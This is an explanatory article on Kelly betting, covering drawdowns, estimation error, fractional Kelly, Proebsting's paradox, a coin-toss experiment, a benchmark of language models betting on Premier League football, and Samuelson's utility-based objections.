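The growth criterion imposes this caution even against very unlikely losses, which *Kelly Betting Can Be Too Conservative* (2017) treats as a defect. If the 60/40 bet also had a one-in-a-billion chance of costing ten times the stake, a bettor who staked 10% or more could lose everything. Her growth rate would then be minus infinity, so the Kelly stake would drop from 20% to just under 10%. The Kelly stake is zero if the possible loss has no upper limit, as when an investor sells borrowed shares and must later buy them back, however high the price.

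A bettor who cannot go broke can still lose most of her money along the way. Thorp calculates the probability of this in a continuous model, in which wealth moves without jumps and the bettor adjusts her stake at every instant. Her log wealth drifts upwards at the growth rate g and fluctuates at random with variance v per unit of time. The chance that she ever falls to a fraction x of her starting wealth is x raised to the power 2g/v, which is the limit of the gambler's ruin formula as the steps become very small. If she stakes c times the Kelly amount, with c below 2, the exponent is 2/c − 1. For full Kelly the exponent is 1, so the chance is x. Half Kelly, a form of fractional Kelly betting in which the bettor stakes a fixed part of the Kelly amount, has an exponent of 3, so the chance is x³.

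| Stake | Ever falls to half | Ever falls to a tenth | Doubles before halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Kelly | 50% | 10% | 67% |
| Half Kelly | 12.5% | 0.1% | 89% |
| Quarter Kelly | 0.8% | 1 in 10 million | 99% |

The law for full Kelly is nearly right on the 60/40 coin, by an argument similar to de Moivre's with counters. The expected value of 1 divided by the bettor's wealth stays the same from round to round, since 0.6/1.2 + 0.4/0.8 = 1. With a starting wealth of 1, she has between 0.4 and 0.5 when she first falls below a half, so the reciprocal is between 2 and 2.5. If she never falls below a half, her wealth eventually grows without limit and the reciprocal goes to zero. For the average to stay at 1, her chance of ever falling below half must be between 40% and 50%.

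No general formula exists for the risk, as *Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling* (2016) notes, and a bettor has to estimate it by simulation. But she can limit it. *Optimal sports betting strategies in practice* (2021) adopts a condition from that work that keeps the chance of ever falling below a fraction α of starting wealth to at most β. The bettor sets λ = ln β/ln α and chooses stakes for which the wealth multiplier, raised to the power −λ, has an expected value of at most 1. If she accepts at most a 10% chance of ever losing half her money on the 60/40 coin, she can stake about 9.3% of her wealth each round, which gives a growth rate of 1.4% a round instead of 2.0%.

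These figures measure falls from the starting wealth. Falls from a later peak are far more common, and over an endless game they are certain. The 60/40 coin will eventually land tails ten times in a row, which costs a Kelly bettor 89% of the wealth she has at the time. *On Kelly Betting* (2017) gives the extreme case of a coin that lands heads 99% of the time, for which the Kelly stake is 98%. Over 252 bets she has a 92% chance of at least one loss, and each loss takes 98% of her money. But six wins in a row multiply her wealth by 60, so if her first loss comes after six or more wins, that loss still leaves her with more than she started with. The chance that she loses before then is about 6%.

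### Minimum stakes

Casinos and bookmakers set a minimum bet, which makes gambler's ruin possible again. Suppose the minimum is $1 and a Kelly bettor on the 60/40 coin starts with $10. Once she has less than $5, the Kelly stake is below the minimum, so she has to overbet or leave. If she continues with one-dollar bets, she goes broke with probability (2/3)⁴, or about 20%. Her chance of falling below $5 is between 40% and 50%, so her overall risk of ruin is between 8% and 10%. If she had bet one dollar a round from the start, that risk would have been 1.7%.

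If the bettor starts with $1,000, the same calculation gives a risk of less than 1 in 1,000. Thorp therefore considers the problem negligible for a bettor whose capital is large compared with the minimum bet.

A bettor who accounts for such a floor should stake less. *Boundary-Induced Apparent Risk Aversion in Nonergodic Multiplicative Growth* (2026) analyses a continuous model in which growth stops permanently when wealth hits a lower boundary. Hitting it has a fixed cost and also forfeits growth for the remaining time. Both the chance of hitting the boundary and the expected time lost rise with the stake. The stake that maximises expected log wealth is therefore strictly below Kelly whenever the bettor can reach the boundary before the game ends.

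If a bettor cannot reach the floor, the Kelly stake remains optimal. A bettor with $100 who stakes 20% a round and must stop below $5 still has $5.50 after thirteen straight losses, so she can ignore the floor in a game of thirteen rounds or fewer. In a very long game, the fixed penalty for hitting the floor is small compared with the total growth at stake, but the growth she forfeits by stopping still matters because it increases with the length of the game.

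## Kelly betting when the odds are misjudged

A bettor who thinks the 60/40 coin lands heads 70% of the time will stake 40% of her wealth on each toss, since that is the Kelly stake for a 70% chance at even money. Every bet is in her favour and her expected wealth grows by 8% a round, but her long-run growth rate is −0.2% a round. If 600 of the first 1,000 tosses land heads, she will have about 9% of her starting wealth left.

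The guarantees that Kelly and Breiman proved apply to a bettor who knows the true probabilities, which few people do outside casinos. *Optimal sports betting strategies in practice* points out that the usual formulas treat estimated probabilities as if they were true, and that the resulting stakes are often sensitive to even slight errors in the estimates.

### The bettor's error and the market's

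The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another. If the true probability of outcome x is p(x) and someone believes it is q(x), the divergence of the belief from the truth is

D(p ‖ q) = the sum over all outcomes of p(x) × ln(p(x)/q(x)).

It is zero if the belief is exactly right and positive otherwise.

The odds also express a belief, because each price implies a probability. If the bookmaker takes no cut, a Kelly bettor's wealth is multiplied in each round by the probability she gave to the actual outcome, divided by the probability that the odds implied. Her growth rate is the average logarithm of that ratio. Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *KellyBench*, a paper about language models that bet on football, write it as the difference between two divergences:

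growth rate = D(truth ‖ market) − D(truth ‖ bettor).

For the bettor who believes in 70%, the market's divergence from the true probability of 60% is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.5) = 0.02014. Her own is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.3) = 0.02258. Her expected log growth rate is the first minus the second, or −0.0024 a round. She is right that the coin favours heads, but by this measure the 50% implied by even-money odds is slightly closer to the truth than her 70%. Had she believed in 65%, she would still have been wrong, but her wealth would have grown by 1.5% a round.

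For probabilities near one half, the divergence is roughly twice the square of the gap. The bettor therefore makes money only if her error is smaller than the market's, and a small edge requires a very precise estimate. Suppose she estimates a coin's chance of heads from past tosses and then bets on whichever side looks better. Her expected growth rate becomes positive after about 25 tosses if the true chance of heads is 60%, but only after about 2,500 if it is 51%.

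### Overbetting and underbetting

The table shows the 60/40 coin at even money for bettors with different beliefs. Growth rates are per round.

| Believed chance of heads | Full Kelly stake | Growth she expects | Actual growth, full Kelly | Actual growth, half Kelly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 55% | 10% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| 60% | 20% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 70% | 40% | 8.2% | −0.2% | 2.0% |
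| 80% | 60% | 19.3% | −8.5% | 1.5% |
| 90% | 80% | 36.8% | −29.1% | −0.2% |

Small errors in either direction reduce growth by about the same amount. A bettor who stakes 10% and one who stakes 30% both grow their wealth at about 1.5% a round. But by Thorp's continuous approximation, the bettor who stakes 30% has a 79% chance of ever falling to half the starting wealth, compared with 12.5% for the one who stakes 10% (half Kelly).

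Greatly overrating the chance of heads can also hurt growth more than greatly underrating it. A bettor who underrates heads but never bets on tails will at worst bet nothing and earn nothing. If she overrates heads, her wealth can shrink arbitrarily fast, and if she is certain of heads, she stakes everything and goes broke at the first tail.

Errors in estimating the odds reduce growth even when they average out to zero. Suppose a bettor's estimate for each toss of the 60/40 coin is 50% or 70%, with equal probability. She then stakes either nothing or 40% of her wealth, which shrinks by about 0.1% a round in the long run.

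In practice the errors often don't cancel out, because people choose bets that look good. Suppose someone tosses each of 1,000 fair coins 100 times. About 28 will land heads at least 60 times. A bettor who picks out those coins and trusts the record will stake 20% or more on each toss and lose at least 2% a round. Metel (2017), in *Kelly betting on horse races with uncertainty in probability estimates*, notes that using estimates instead of the true values leads to overbetting, which raises risk and lowers returns.

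### Staking a fraction

The usual remedy is fractional Kelly. In the table, half Kelly lowers growth by about half a percentage point a round for a bettor with correct beliefs. If her estimate is 80%, half Kelly turns a loss of 8.5% a round into a gain of 1.5%. The bettor whose estimate switches between 50% and 70% would gain about 1% a round with half Kelly.

*Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (2012) shows that staking a fraction λ of the Kelly amount is equivalent to staking the full Kelly amount on a revised belief, λ × (own probability) + (1 − λ) × (market probability). At even money, where the market probability is 50%, a half-Kelly bettor who thinks the probability of winning is 70% stakes 20% of her bankroll, as would a full-Kelly bettor who thinks it is 60%. A bettor can therefore choose λ according to how much she trusts her own estimate compared with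 the market's. The paper relates this to the number of observations behind each estimate. If hers reflects 100 past tosses and the market's reflects 300, hers should get a weight of a quarter, so she should bet quarter Kelly.

*Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) asks whether bettors could do better if they knew how accurate their estimates typically are and adjusted their stakes. For small edges, and errors that average out to zero, they can. The best fraction of Kelly to stake is

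edge² / (edge² + error²),

where the edge is the gap between the true and the market probability, and error² is the average squared error of the estimate. For a 51% coin at even money and an estimate from 2,500 tosses, this gives one half. An estimate from 10,000 tosses justifies 80% of Kelly, and one from 100 tosses only about 4%.

If a bettor stakes the right fraction of her estimated Kelly bet, her expected growth rate is positive however noisy her estimates are. But she can only work out that fraction if she knows the size of her true edge, and then she would not need an estimate. Half Kelly is a guess at the right fraction. It also can't create an edge, so a half Kelly bettor still loses about 0.5% a round on the fair coins that happened to land heads 60 times.

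Another simple and very common safeguard is a maximum stake. *Optimal sports betting strategies in practice* notes that bookmakers often impose one anyway. *Tackling estimation risk in Kelly investing using options* (2025) still describes estimation error as an open problem for Kelly investors. It studies a market in which the price can move in only two ways each period, and proves that an investor who can also buy options (contracts to buy or sell at a set price on a set date) has optimal Kelly strategies that are robust to such errors. It also shows that a suitable mix of two Kelly portfolios is robust in the long term.

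Mixing might help a bettor who is unsure of the coin's odds. Suppose she splits $100 evenly between two accounts and never moves money between them. She bets the first as if heads had a 60% chance and the second as if it had a 70% chance. The first account grows at 2% a round, so in the long run her total does too, and she has at least half of what she would have had if she had put all $100 in the first account.

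None of this helps much with a loss that is missing from the data. *Kelly Betting Can Be Too Conservative* finds that a sample of past results often supports much larger bets than the true probabilities do, and it treats these bets as "golden" opportunities that the theory wrongly rejects. But a record of 1,000 past bets on the 60/40 coin will almost certainly not include a one-in-a-billion loss of ten times the stake, so the bettor will stake about 20% of her wealth, roughly twice the true Kelly stake. Over 1,000 rounds, this adds a one-in-a-million risk of ruin, which most people would probably accept. But the risk recurs every round, so she will eventually be ruined if she plays indefinitely.

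### Proebsting's paradox

Even a bettor who knows the probability of winning can overstake if she is wrong about which bets will be available later. Thorp published an example in 2008 that Todd Proebsting had sent him.

Suppose a bet wins half the time and pays 2 to 1, so the Kelly stake is 25% of wealth. After the bettor stakes this amount, but before the result is known, the bookmaker raises the payout on new bets to 5 to 1. The first bet still pays 2 to 1. If she now stakes a further fraction f of her starting wealth, she will have 1.5 + 5f times that wealth if she wins and 0.75 − f times if she loses. The expected logarithm is highest at f = 0.225, which brings her total stake to 47.5%. This is more than the 40% she would have staked if the bookmaker had offered 5 to 1 from the beginning, because part of her money is at the lower odds.

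One way to understand this is to imagine her cancelling the first bet at current prices. Staking 12.5% of her starting wealth at 5 to 1 would leave her better off than her original bet by 12.5% of that wealth, whether she wins or loses. Her old bet is therefore worth −12.5% of her starting wealth, and she is in the same position as someone with 87.5% of that wealth and no bet. That person would stake 40% of what she has at 5 to 1, and end up with 2.625 times the original wealth after a win and 0.525 times after a loss, as in the first calculation.

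Thorp extended the example to a series of offers on the same event that pay 2 to 1, then 4 to 1, 8 to 1 and so on. The Kelly bettor adds to her stake each time, so after n offers she has staked 1 − (3/4)ⁿ of her wealth, which is 58% after three offers and 94% after ten. As the offers continue, this share approaches 100%, and she has a 50% chance of losing practically everything. If she had waited for a later offer and bet only on that one, she would never have staked more than half.

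Her mistake is to treat each offer as the last. If she knows at the start that there is a 50% chance of a later offer at 5 to 1, her best stake at 2 to 1 is zero. Investors face a similar problem when a share they own gets cheaper. Suppose a trader may hold at most $1 million of any one share and buys that much at $20. When the price falls to $10, his holding is worth $500,000, so he can buy another $500,000 worth, and he can do the same again at $5. He loses $500,000 each time the price halves, so his total loss can go far beyond the $1 million limit.

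### Betting on a coin with known odds

Players in Haghani and Dewey's experiment did not need to estimate the odds, because the instructions included the coin's 60% chance of heads in bold. They could bet any amount on either side, and learned of the $250 cap only when they placed a bet that could reach it.

About 13 players (21%) reached the maximum, which the experimenters counted as finishing with at least $200, while 28% went bust. The rest ended with $75 on average, and the average payout across all players was $91. A third of the players finished with less than they started with.

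The average stake was 15% of the player's balance, which is close to a sensible amount for a game with a cap. But most players varied their stakes erratically, betting too little and then too much. Swings in the stake reduce the growth rate in the same way as swings in the estimate. Someone who alternates between staking nothing and 40% stakes 20% on average but has a slightly negative growth rate. Quite a few players thought it best to raise the stake after a loss. Others made small, constant bets, apparently to avoid going bust.

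Forty-one players also bet on tails at least once, and 29 did so more than five times, although each dollar bet on tails loses 20 cents on average. Doubt about the coin doesn't seem to explain this. Three quarters of those who answered a question about it afterwards believed that the coin had a 60% chance of landing heads, and the 13 players who bet on tails most often were more likely to do so after a run of heads. Only five of the 61 players had heard of the Kelly criterion, and one of them barely doubled his money while another only broke even after about 100 flips.

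Haghani and Dewey also simulated players who always stake the same fraction of their balance. About 95% of players who stake 10%, 15% or 20% reach the cap, compared with about 70% of those who stake 5% or 40%. Players who stake 5% and miss the cap nearly always still have more than $25, while most of those who stake 40% and miss it have less than $2.

The contrast between 21% and 95% probably overstates how badly the players staked. The simulated figures fit a game of 300 flips, the most the software allowed in half an hour, but the players made an average of only 119 each (7,253 in total). In 119 flips, someone who always stakes 20% reaches the cap only about 65% of the time. Some players stopped early because they had gone bust or reached the cap, but others played slowly. The 28% who went bust are stronger evidence of bad staking, since a Kelly bettor would have had almost no chance of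 falling that low.

### A season of football bets

KellyBench, which the company General Reasoning released in April 2026, tests forecasting and staking together. Grady and colleagues had language models bet through a replay of the 2023–24 English Premier League season. Each model received match results, past odds and player statistics, and could write and run its own forecasting programs. On each of 120 matchdays, it received real bookmakers' odds, placed at least one bet of a penny or more, and then received the results. Its score for the day was the change in the logarithm of its balance, so the Kelly strategy gives the highest expected score. Five models played the season five times each.

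| Model | Mean return | Best run | Worst run | Runs ruined | Log loss above the market's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0 of 5 | 0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0 of 5 | 0.016 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 1 of 5 | 0.054 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 3 of 5 | 0.068 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 2 of 5 | 0.080 |

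Every model lost money on average. Only 3 of the 25 runs ended in profit, and 6 ended in ruin.

The last column measures forecasting by log loss, which is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened, so lower is better. All five models had a higher log loss than the odds on the bets they placed. By the divergence formula, this gap is roughly the growth that a full Kelly bettor with the same beliefs would lose on each bet, even if the bookmaker took no cut. GPT-5.4 placed 115 bets in an average run, and at 0.016 a bet, full Kelly betting would have lost about 84% of its balance. It lost far less because it bet much smaller amounts.

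No staking method makes money in the long run from forecasts like these, so the best response is to bet as little as the rules allow. GPT-5.4 did this in one run. It compared its forecasts with the odds, concluded that it could not beat them, and placed one-penny bets on 60% of matchdays.

Staking a fraction of the Kelly amount limits the loss from a bad forecast. On opening day, Claude Opus 4.6's program gave Burnley, a newly promoted team, a 40% chance of beating Manchester City, the reigning champions, while the odds implied 12.5%. Full Kelly would have staked about £69 of the model's £220. The model staked quarter Kelly, £17, and lost it along with two smaller bets on the match. A fraction of Kelly does not always prevent ruin, however. One GLM-5 run also staked quarter Kelly and was bankrupt by matchday 76.

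Several models never carried out the staking they had planned. Nearly all of them discussed Kelly betting in their reasoning, but in 9 of the 25 runs the model used no Kelly rule or other principled method to place its bets, and in 7 it wrote Kelly code that it never called. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct quarter Kelly function in one run, but repeated formatting errors kept it from using the function, and the run ended when the model accidentally staked 98% of its balance on a single match. In one of the ruined Gemini runs, the model placed thirteen bets at once on the second matchday, staking 38% of its balance, and never recovered.

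Grady and colleagues conclude that weak forecasts were the main cause of the losses and that poor staking often made them worse. The evidence supports this but doesn't fully separate the two causes, because the models with the worst forecasts also tended to stake badly. The coin experiment is a cleaner test of staking because everyone knew the odds.

The bookmaker's margin made it hard to profit. The implied probabilities for each match added up to about 105.3%, so someone who spread her money across the outcomes in proportion to them would lose about 5% of it. A person with two years' experience of football modelling, who had a week to build a model, made 5.1% on the same season with 39 bets. By that model's probabilities, those bets had a 38% chance of losing money. A deep learning researcher who was new to betting lost 4.3%.

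Grady and colleagues tested only one season, and all 25 runs bet on the same matches, so an unusual set of results would have affected every run. Luck also mattered a lot within runs. GPT-5.4's most profitable run was saved by an £8.64 bet at long odds that returned £86.40. The season ended before the developers finished collecting the models' training data, so the models may have known some of the scores. GPT-5.4 recalled that Burnley had lost 3–0 to Manchester City, but followed its statistical model instead. Knowing scores should have helped the models, yet they still lost money. Newer models have since replaced all five and may well bet better. Even Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 0.7% on average over three runs when the researchers showed it the experts' checklist for grading strategies, which gives points for fractional Kelly staking and for special treatment of promoted teams.

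## Whether the fastest growth is what a bettor should want

The results that Kelly and Breiman proved say what happens to a bettor's money if she knows the odds and bets Kelly. To conclude that she ought to bet this way, she also needs a premise about what to prefer. The argument could run as follows:

1. The gamble will repeat for a long time.
2. In a long series of gambles, a Kelly bettor almost surely ends up ahead of any rival who keeps staking differently.
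3. People ought to prefer a strategy that almost surely ends up ahead.
4. Therefore, people ought to bet Kelly.

The economist Paul Samuelson attacked this argument for more than forty years. Ziemba (2016) writes in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* that most finance academics and professionals do not recommend Kelly betting, partly because of Samuelson. Ziemba has used Kelly methods in his own trading but accepts that Samuelson's points are theoretically correct.

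### How long the game lasts

The first premise is true of only some investors. In *Portfolio Choice and the Kelly Criterion*, Thorp (1971) recommends the criterion to most managers of institutional funds and to wealthy families who spend only a small fraction of what they own. Someone who needs her savings in twenty years and decides once a year how to invest them has only twenty rounds. In twenty rounds of the 60/40 coin game, a Kelly bettor has about a 60% chance of finishing ahead of someone who stakes 10%. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* finds that the "long run" can be quite long for risky investments such as business ventures, though a moderate number of plays may be enough when the risk is low.

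The second premise is exactly true only of a game that never ends. A bettor has to stop playing at some point to spend her money, and she may have done very badly by then. Ziemba reports a simulation in which a bettor starts with $1,000 and makes 700 bets, each of which returns $1.14 on average for every dollar staked. In 1,000 repetitions, the median result was $17,269 with full Kelly stakes and $8,043 with half Kelly. The bettor multiplied her money more than a hundredfold in 166 repetitions with full Kelly and in one with half Kelly. But she failed to make a profit in 130 repetitions with full Kelly, compared with 46 with half Kelly, and her worst result with full Kelly was $18.

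### A hundred bets at lunch

Even a very high chance of coming out ahead may not be a good enough reason to bet. Samuelson (1963), in *Risk and Uncertainty*, describes offering a colleague a coin toss in which he would either win $200 or lose $100. The colleague refused because he would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain, but said he would accept a hundred such tosses. A hundred tosses have an expected gain of $5,000 and less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of a net loss.

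Samuelson proved that this pair of answers can be inconsistent. Suppose that the colleague maximises expected utility, meaning the average value to him of the possible outcomes, and that he would refuse a single toss at any level of wealth he might reach during the series. After 99 tosses, he would rather not make the last one, so he prefers a series of 99 to a series of 100. By the same reasoning, he prefers 98 tosses to 99, and so on down to none.

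The proof does not cover someone who would accept the toss if she were a little richer. For example, a person with $150 who values money by its logarithm would refuse this toss, but she would accept it if she had more than $200. Samuelson acknowledged this limit in a footnote. The finance economist Stephen Ross (1999) later showed that accepting long series of good bets is consistent with expected utility and quite common.

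The colleague seemed to be following the rule that one should choose whatever will more probably leave one better off. The third premise becomes this rule when the game has a last round. Samuelson pointed out that the rule would have people accept a 51% chance of winning a million dollars against a 49% chance of losing a million. It can also lead to circular preferences, which Thorp illustrates with three dice. One has a 3 on every face, the second has four 4s and two 1s, and the third has two 5s and four 2s. The second die beats the first two times in three, the third beats the second five times in nine, and the first beats the third two times in three.

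Thorp replies that "almost surely better" is transitive, so if A almost surely beats B and B almost surely beats C, then A almost surely beats C. He offers an approximate version for finite games, in which if the first two comparisons each fail with probability 5%, the third fails with probability at most 10%. This is enough to defend comparisons between a few strategies in a very long game, though the guarantee weakens with each added comparison. It doesn't answer the million-dollar example, because the rule still ignores how much the bettor wins or loses.

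### Two bettors who should not bet Kelly

Samuelson (1971), in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*, accepts that the Kelly bettor is virtually certain to end up richer in a long game. His main objection is that this does not mean her strategy gives people who value money differently the highest expected utility, either in a game of any finite length or approximately as the game gets longer.

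A bettor who values wealth by its square root gains as much from going from $1 to $4 as from going from $4 to $9. For a bettor who values wealth by −1/wealth, halving her money is twice as bad as doubling it is good. For a bettor who values wealth by its logarithm, halving it is as bad as doubling it is good.

On the 60/40 coin, the square-root bettor chooses the stake f that maximises 0.6 × √(1 + f) + 0.4 × √(1 − f). This expression is largest when his wealth after a win is 1.5² = 2.25 times his wealth after a loss, which requires a stake of 38%. For the logarithm, the best ratio is 1.5, which gives the Kelly stake of 20%. For −1/wealth, it is √1.5, or about 1.22, which gives a stake of 10%.

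These stakes are the same for a game of any length. The square root of a product is the product of the square roots, and the tosses are independent, so the expected square root of final wealth is a product with one factor per round. The bettor maximises the product by maximising each factor. The same reasoning works for 1/wealth, whose average the other bettor wants to minimise.

The last two columns of the table give the guaranteed sum that each bettor would find as good as 100 rounds of play, starting from 1.

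| Utility of wealth | Best stake | Growth rate per round | Value of 100 rounds at own best stake | Value of 100 rounds at the Kelly stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square root | 38% | 0.1% | 50.5 | 19.8 |
| Logarithm | 20% | 2.0% | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| −1/wealth | 10% | 1.5% | 2.8 | 1.0 |

For the square-root bettor, switching to Kelly for 100 rounds is as bad as first losing 61% of his money and then betting his own way. Over 1,000 rounds, it is as bad as first losing more than 99.99%. The −1/wealth bettor finds Kelly betting as good as not betting, however long the game, because the expected value of 1/wealth stays constant at the Kelly stake.

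But the Kelly bettor usually beats them both. She has about an 82% chance of being ahead of the square-root bettor after 100 rounds, and a 99.9% chance after 1,000. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, Samuelson (1979) concedes that the Kelly bettor will "with odds that go to one as N soars, beat me". He still preferred to bet according to his own taste for risk.

In letters to Ziemba, Samuelson named investors like these Tom, Dick and Harriet, and let them buy a stock that is equally likely to quadruple or fall to a quarter of its price. Tom, whose utility is the square root of wealth, puts all his money in the stock. Dick, with logarithmic utility, puts in half, and Harriet, with utility −1/wealth, puts in two ninths. Copying Dick would harm Tom and Harriet, and repeating the bet wouldn't reduce the harm. Ziemba replied that Tom is overbetting and will eventually go bankrupt.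 Tom's growth rate is zero, but his wealth never reaches zero if money is infinitely divisible.

A better reason to doubt the square-root bettor is that he cares so much about very unlikely fortunes. Over 1,000 rounds, half his expected utility comes from games with at least 692 heads, which have about a one-in-a-billion chance. The economist Harry Markowitz thought people with such preferences act absurdly when the game is long. Thorp called that view "unsubstantiated and unreasonable", even though he defended Kelly betting. Someone who finds the bettor's behavior absurd may have good reason to doubt that a vast fortune is worth as much as its square root implies. But that doubt is about the utility function, and the number of rounds can't resolve it.

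### Why a bell curve does not help

After many rounds, the logarithm of wealth roughly follows a bell curve, because it is the sum of many independent changes. Wealth is then approximately log-normal, and the mean and variance of its logarithm describe any strategy. The mean grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while the typical deviation grows only with the square root of that number. Merton and Samuelson (1972) showed in *Fallacy of the log-normal approximation to optimal portfolio decision-making over many periods* that expected utilities calculated from the log-normal curve differ systematically from the true ones, so the slower growth of the deviation does not imply that risk eventually stops mattering or that everyone should maximise growth.

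The conclusion would not follow even if the curve were exact. For the square-root bettor, n rounds would then be worth e raised to the power n × (g + v/4), where g is the growth rate and v is the variance of the change in log wealth per round. Both terms are multiplied by n, so the variance matters as much relative to growth after many rounds as after one.

The curve also approximates extreme outcomes poorly, and these matter a great deal for expected utility. If the square-root bettor used it to judge a stake of 99.9% on the 60/40 coin, each round would seem as good as a guaranteed tripling of his money, even though a win can at most double it. Each round is actually as bad for him as a guaranteed loss of about a quarter of his money. The approximation is sound if each bet changes wealth only slightly, and Merton and Samuelson accept it in the limit where a fixed period contains more and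 more independent steps.

### Growth as a goal

In reply to Samuelson, Thorp gives up the claim that everyone should bet Kelly. He agrees that bettors with different utility functions need different strategies, and he proved that for any two utility functions that differ by more than a change of scale, some one-round investment problem has a different best answer for each. He recommends the criterion only to people with one of the two goals for which Breiman proved it best: to get ahead of rivals in the long run or to reach a large sum as quickly as possible. Thorp considers these goals appropriate for many investors, but not all.

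This defence works, but it replaces the third premise with a condition. The square-root bettor has neither goal. Markowitz, whom Ziemba quotes with approval, traces the disagreement to which utility stays the same regardless of the game's length. If a person's utility for final wealth stays the same, Kelly betting is not even approximately best for the bettors in Samuelson's examples. If her utility for the growth rate achieved stays the same, Kelly betting becomes best as the game gets longer.

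Samuelson argued that maximising the expected average return per round is an arbitrary goal. On the 60/40 coin, a bettor with this goal stakes everything in a one-round game. In a two-round game she maximises the expected square root of her final wealth, so she stakes 38%. She stakes 22% in a ten-round game, and her stake approaches 20% as the number of rounds grows. How she values a given sum therefore depends on how many tosses produced it. That may make sense for a fund manager whose clients compare annual returns, but it makes less sense for someone who wants to buy a house.

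Putting an upper limit on the utility of money does not make Kelly betting the single best strategy either. Suppose a bettor wants only to reach $1 million and can play for as long as she needs. On the 60/40 coin, she will get there by staking any fixed fraction of her wealth above zero and below the critical 39%, provided she can divide her money without limit. Kelly betting is therefore one of infinitely many strategies that work. Samuelson found that when utility has an upper limit and is finite at zero wealth, the optimal strategy for a finite game depends on the bettor's wealth. It is usually riskier than Kelly betting when she is poor and less risky when she is rich.

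In *Competitive Optimality of Logarithmic Investment*, Robert Bell and Thomas Cover (1980) defended Kelly betting without relying on a long run. They considered two investors who each start with one unit of money and want only to finish with more than the other. Before investing, each may exchange their unit for a random sum with the same expected value. An investor can guarantee at least a 50% chance of finishing ahead, even over one round, by exchanging her unit for a sum drawn uniformly between 0 and 2 and then investing it as Kelly prescribes.

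The proof uses Breiman's result that a rival's wealth divided by the Kelly bettor's has an expected value of at most 1. If this ratio is r, the rival beats the randomised Kelly bettor when her random multiplier, drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, is below r, which has a probability of at most r/2. Since r averages at most 1, the rival wins with a probability of at most one half. For example, a rival who stakes everything on one toss of the 60/40 coin beats an ordinary Kelly bettor 60% of the time. When he wins the toss, he has 5/3 of her wealth, so he beats the randomised Kelly bettor in five sixths of those cases, or 50% of the time overall.

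*Game-Theoretic Optimal Portfolios* (Bell and Cover, 1988) extends this to a wide variety of contests and concludes that there is "no essential conflict between good short-term and long-run performance". But the initial exchange sets back a bettor who wants growth. It reduces her expected log wealth by 0.31, about what fifteen rounds of Kelly betting on the 60/40 coin would add. The result is useful to someone who wants to beat a competitor, which is not the aim of either of Samuelson's bettors.

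### Donors who value every dollar equally

Some people who plan to give their money away say that each further dollar does as much good as the last. They don't need the money themselves, and the problems they want to solve are much larger than their budgets. Such a donor is risk-neutral, meaning he cares only about the expected amount of money. Thorp notes that someone with this goal should stake everything on every toss of a favourable coin.

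If the game has no fixed last round, this advice doesn't even give the donor a best plan. On the 60/40 coin, however late he plans to stop, adding one more round raises the expected value by 20%. If he keeps putting off the end for this reason, he will almost surely have nothing to give.

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, defended something close to this view. In a 2020 Twitter thread, he considered a person with $100,000 offered a bet that wins 10% of the time and pays 10,000 times the stake. The Kelly stake is about $10,000, but he said he would stake more like $50,000 because his utility was closer to linear than logarithmic. In 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked him on the podcast *Conversations with Tyler* about a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth elsewhere and a 49% chance of destroying everything. Bankman-Fried said he would play,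 assuming the two worlds did not interact.

Cowen replied that if Bankman-Fried kept playing double or nothing, there would almost certainly be nothing left. Bankman-Fried answered that the outcome might instead be "an enormously valuable existence". Both were right about the odds. After ten rounds, the expected value is 22% higher than at the start, but the chance that anything remains is about 1 in 840. Anyone who accepts this bet must think the small chance of a very large gain outweighs the near certainty of losing everything. FTX went bankrupt later that year, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023. These events are little evidence for or against the theory, because he was gambling with customers' money, which he had no right to use.

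Another reply is that a donor funds the best projects first, so additional money eventually does less good. A limit on how much a cause can use may even reverse the advice. Suppose a donor has $1 million, a charity can use up to $10 million, and he can bet on the 60/40 coin for as long as he likes. If he stakes everything each time, or just enough to reach $10 million when that is less, he has a 19% chance of reaching it. If he bets $100,000 at a time, his chance is 98%. He values every dollar equally up to the limit, yet betting small gives him the higher expected donation. For a small donor to a large cause, the limit may be too far away to matter, which makes risk neutrality easier to justify.

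In 2021, users of the discussion site LessWrong debated whether the Kelly criterion is anything more than logarithmic utility. SimonM argued that it is, because Kelly betting maximises growth and the median outcome of a long game, whatever the bettor's utility function. Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of rational agents, replied that someone who maximises expected utility has a reason to bet Kelly only if her utility is at least approximately logarithmic. A later post, *Kelly betting vs expectation maximization*, argues that each method is best for a different class of problems.

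SimonM's mathematical claim is compatible with Demski's reply, because even if the claim is true, a bettor needs a reason to care about the median. If she cared only about the median, she would ignore a 49% chance of ruin in a single bet. If she cares about expected donations, the average is what matters to her, and it is highest when she bets everything. A longer game does not make the median more important to her.

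### A St Petersburg game for the logarithm

Logarithmic utility is older than the Kelly criterion. Daniel Bernoulli proposed it in 1738 to explain why people would pay only a few dollars for a game with an infinite expected payout. In this game, now called the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The payout is $1 if the first head comes on the first toss, $2 on the second, $4 on the third and so on. Each possible length of the game adds 50 cents to the expected payout, so the total is infinite. But for someone with $1,000 and logarithmic utility, the game is worth only about $6.

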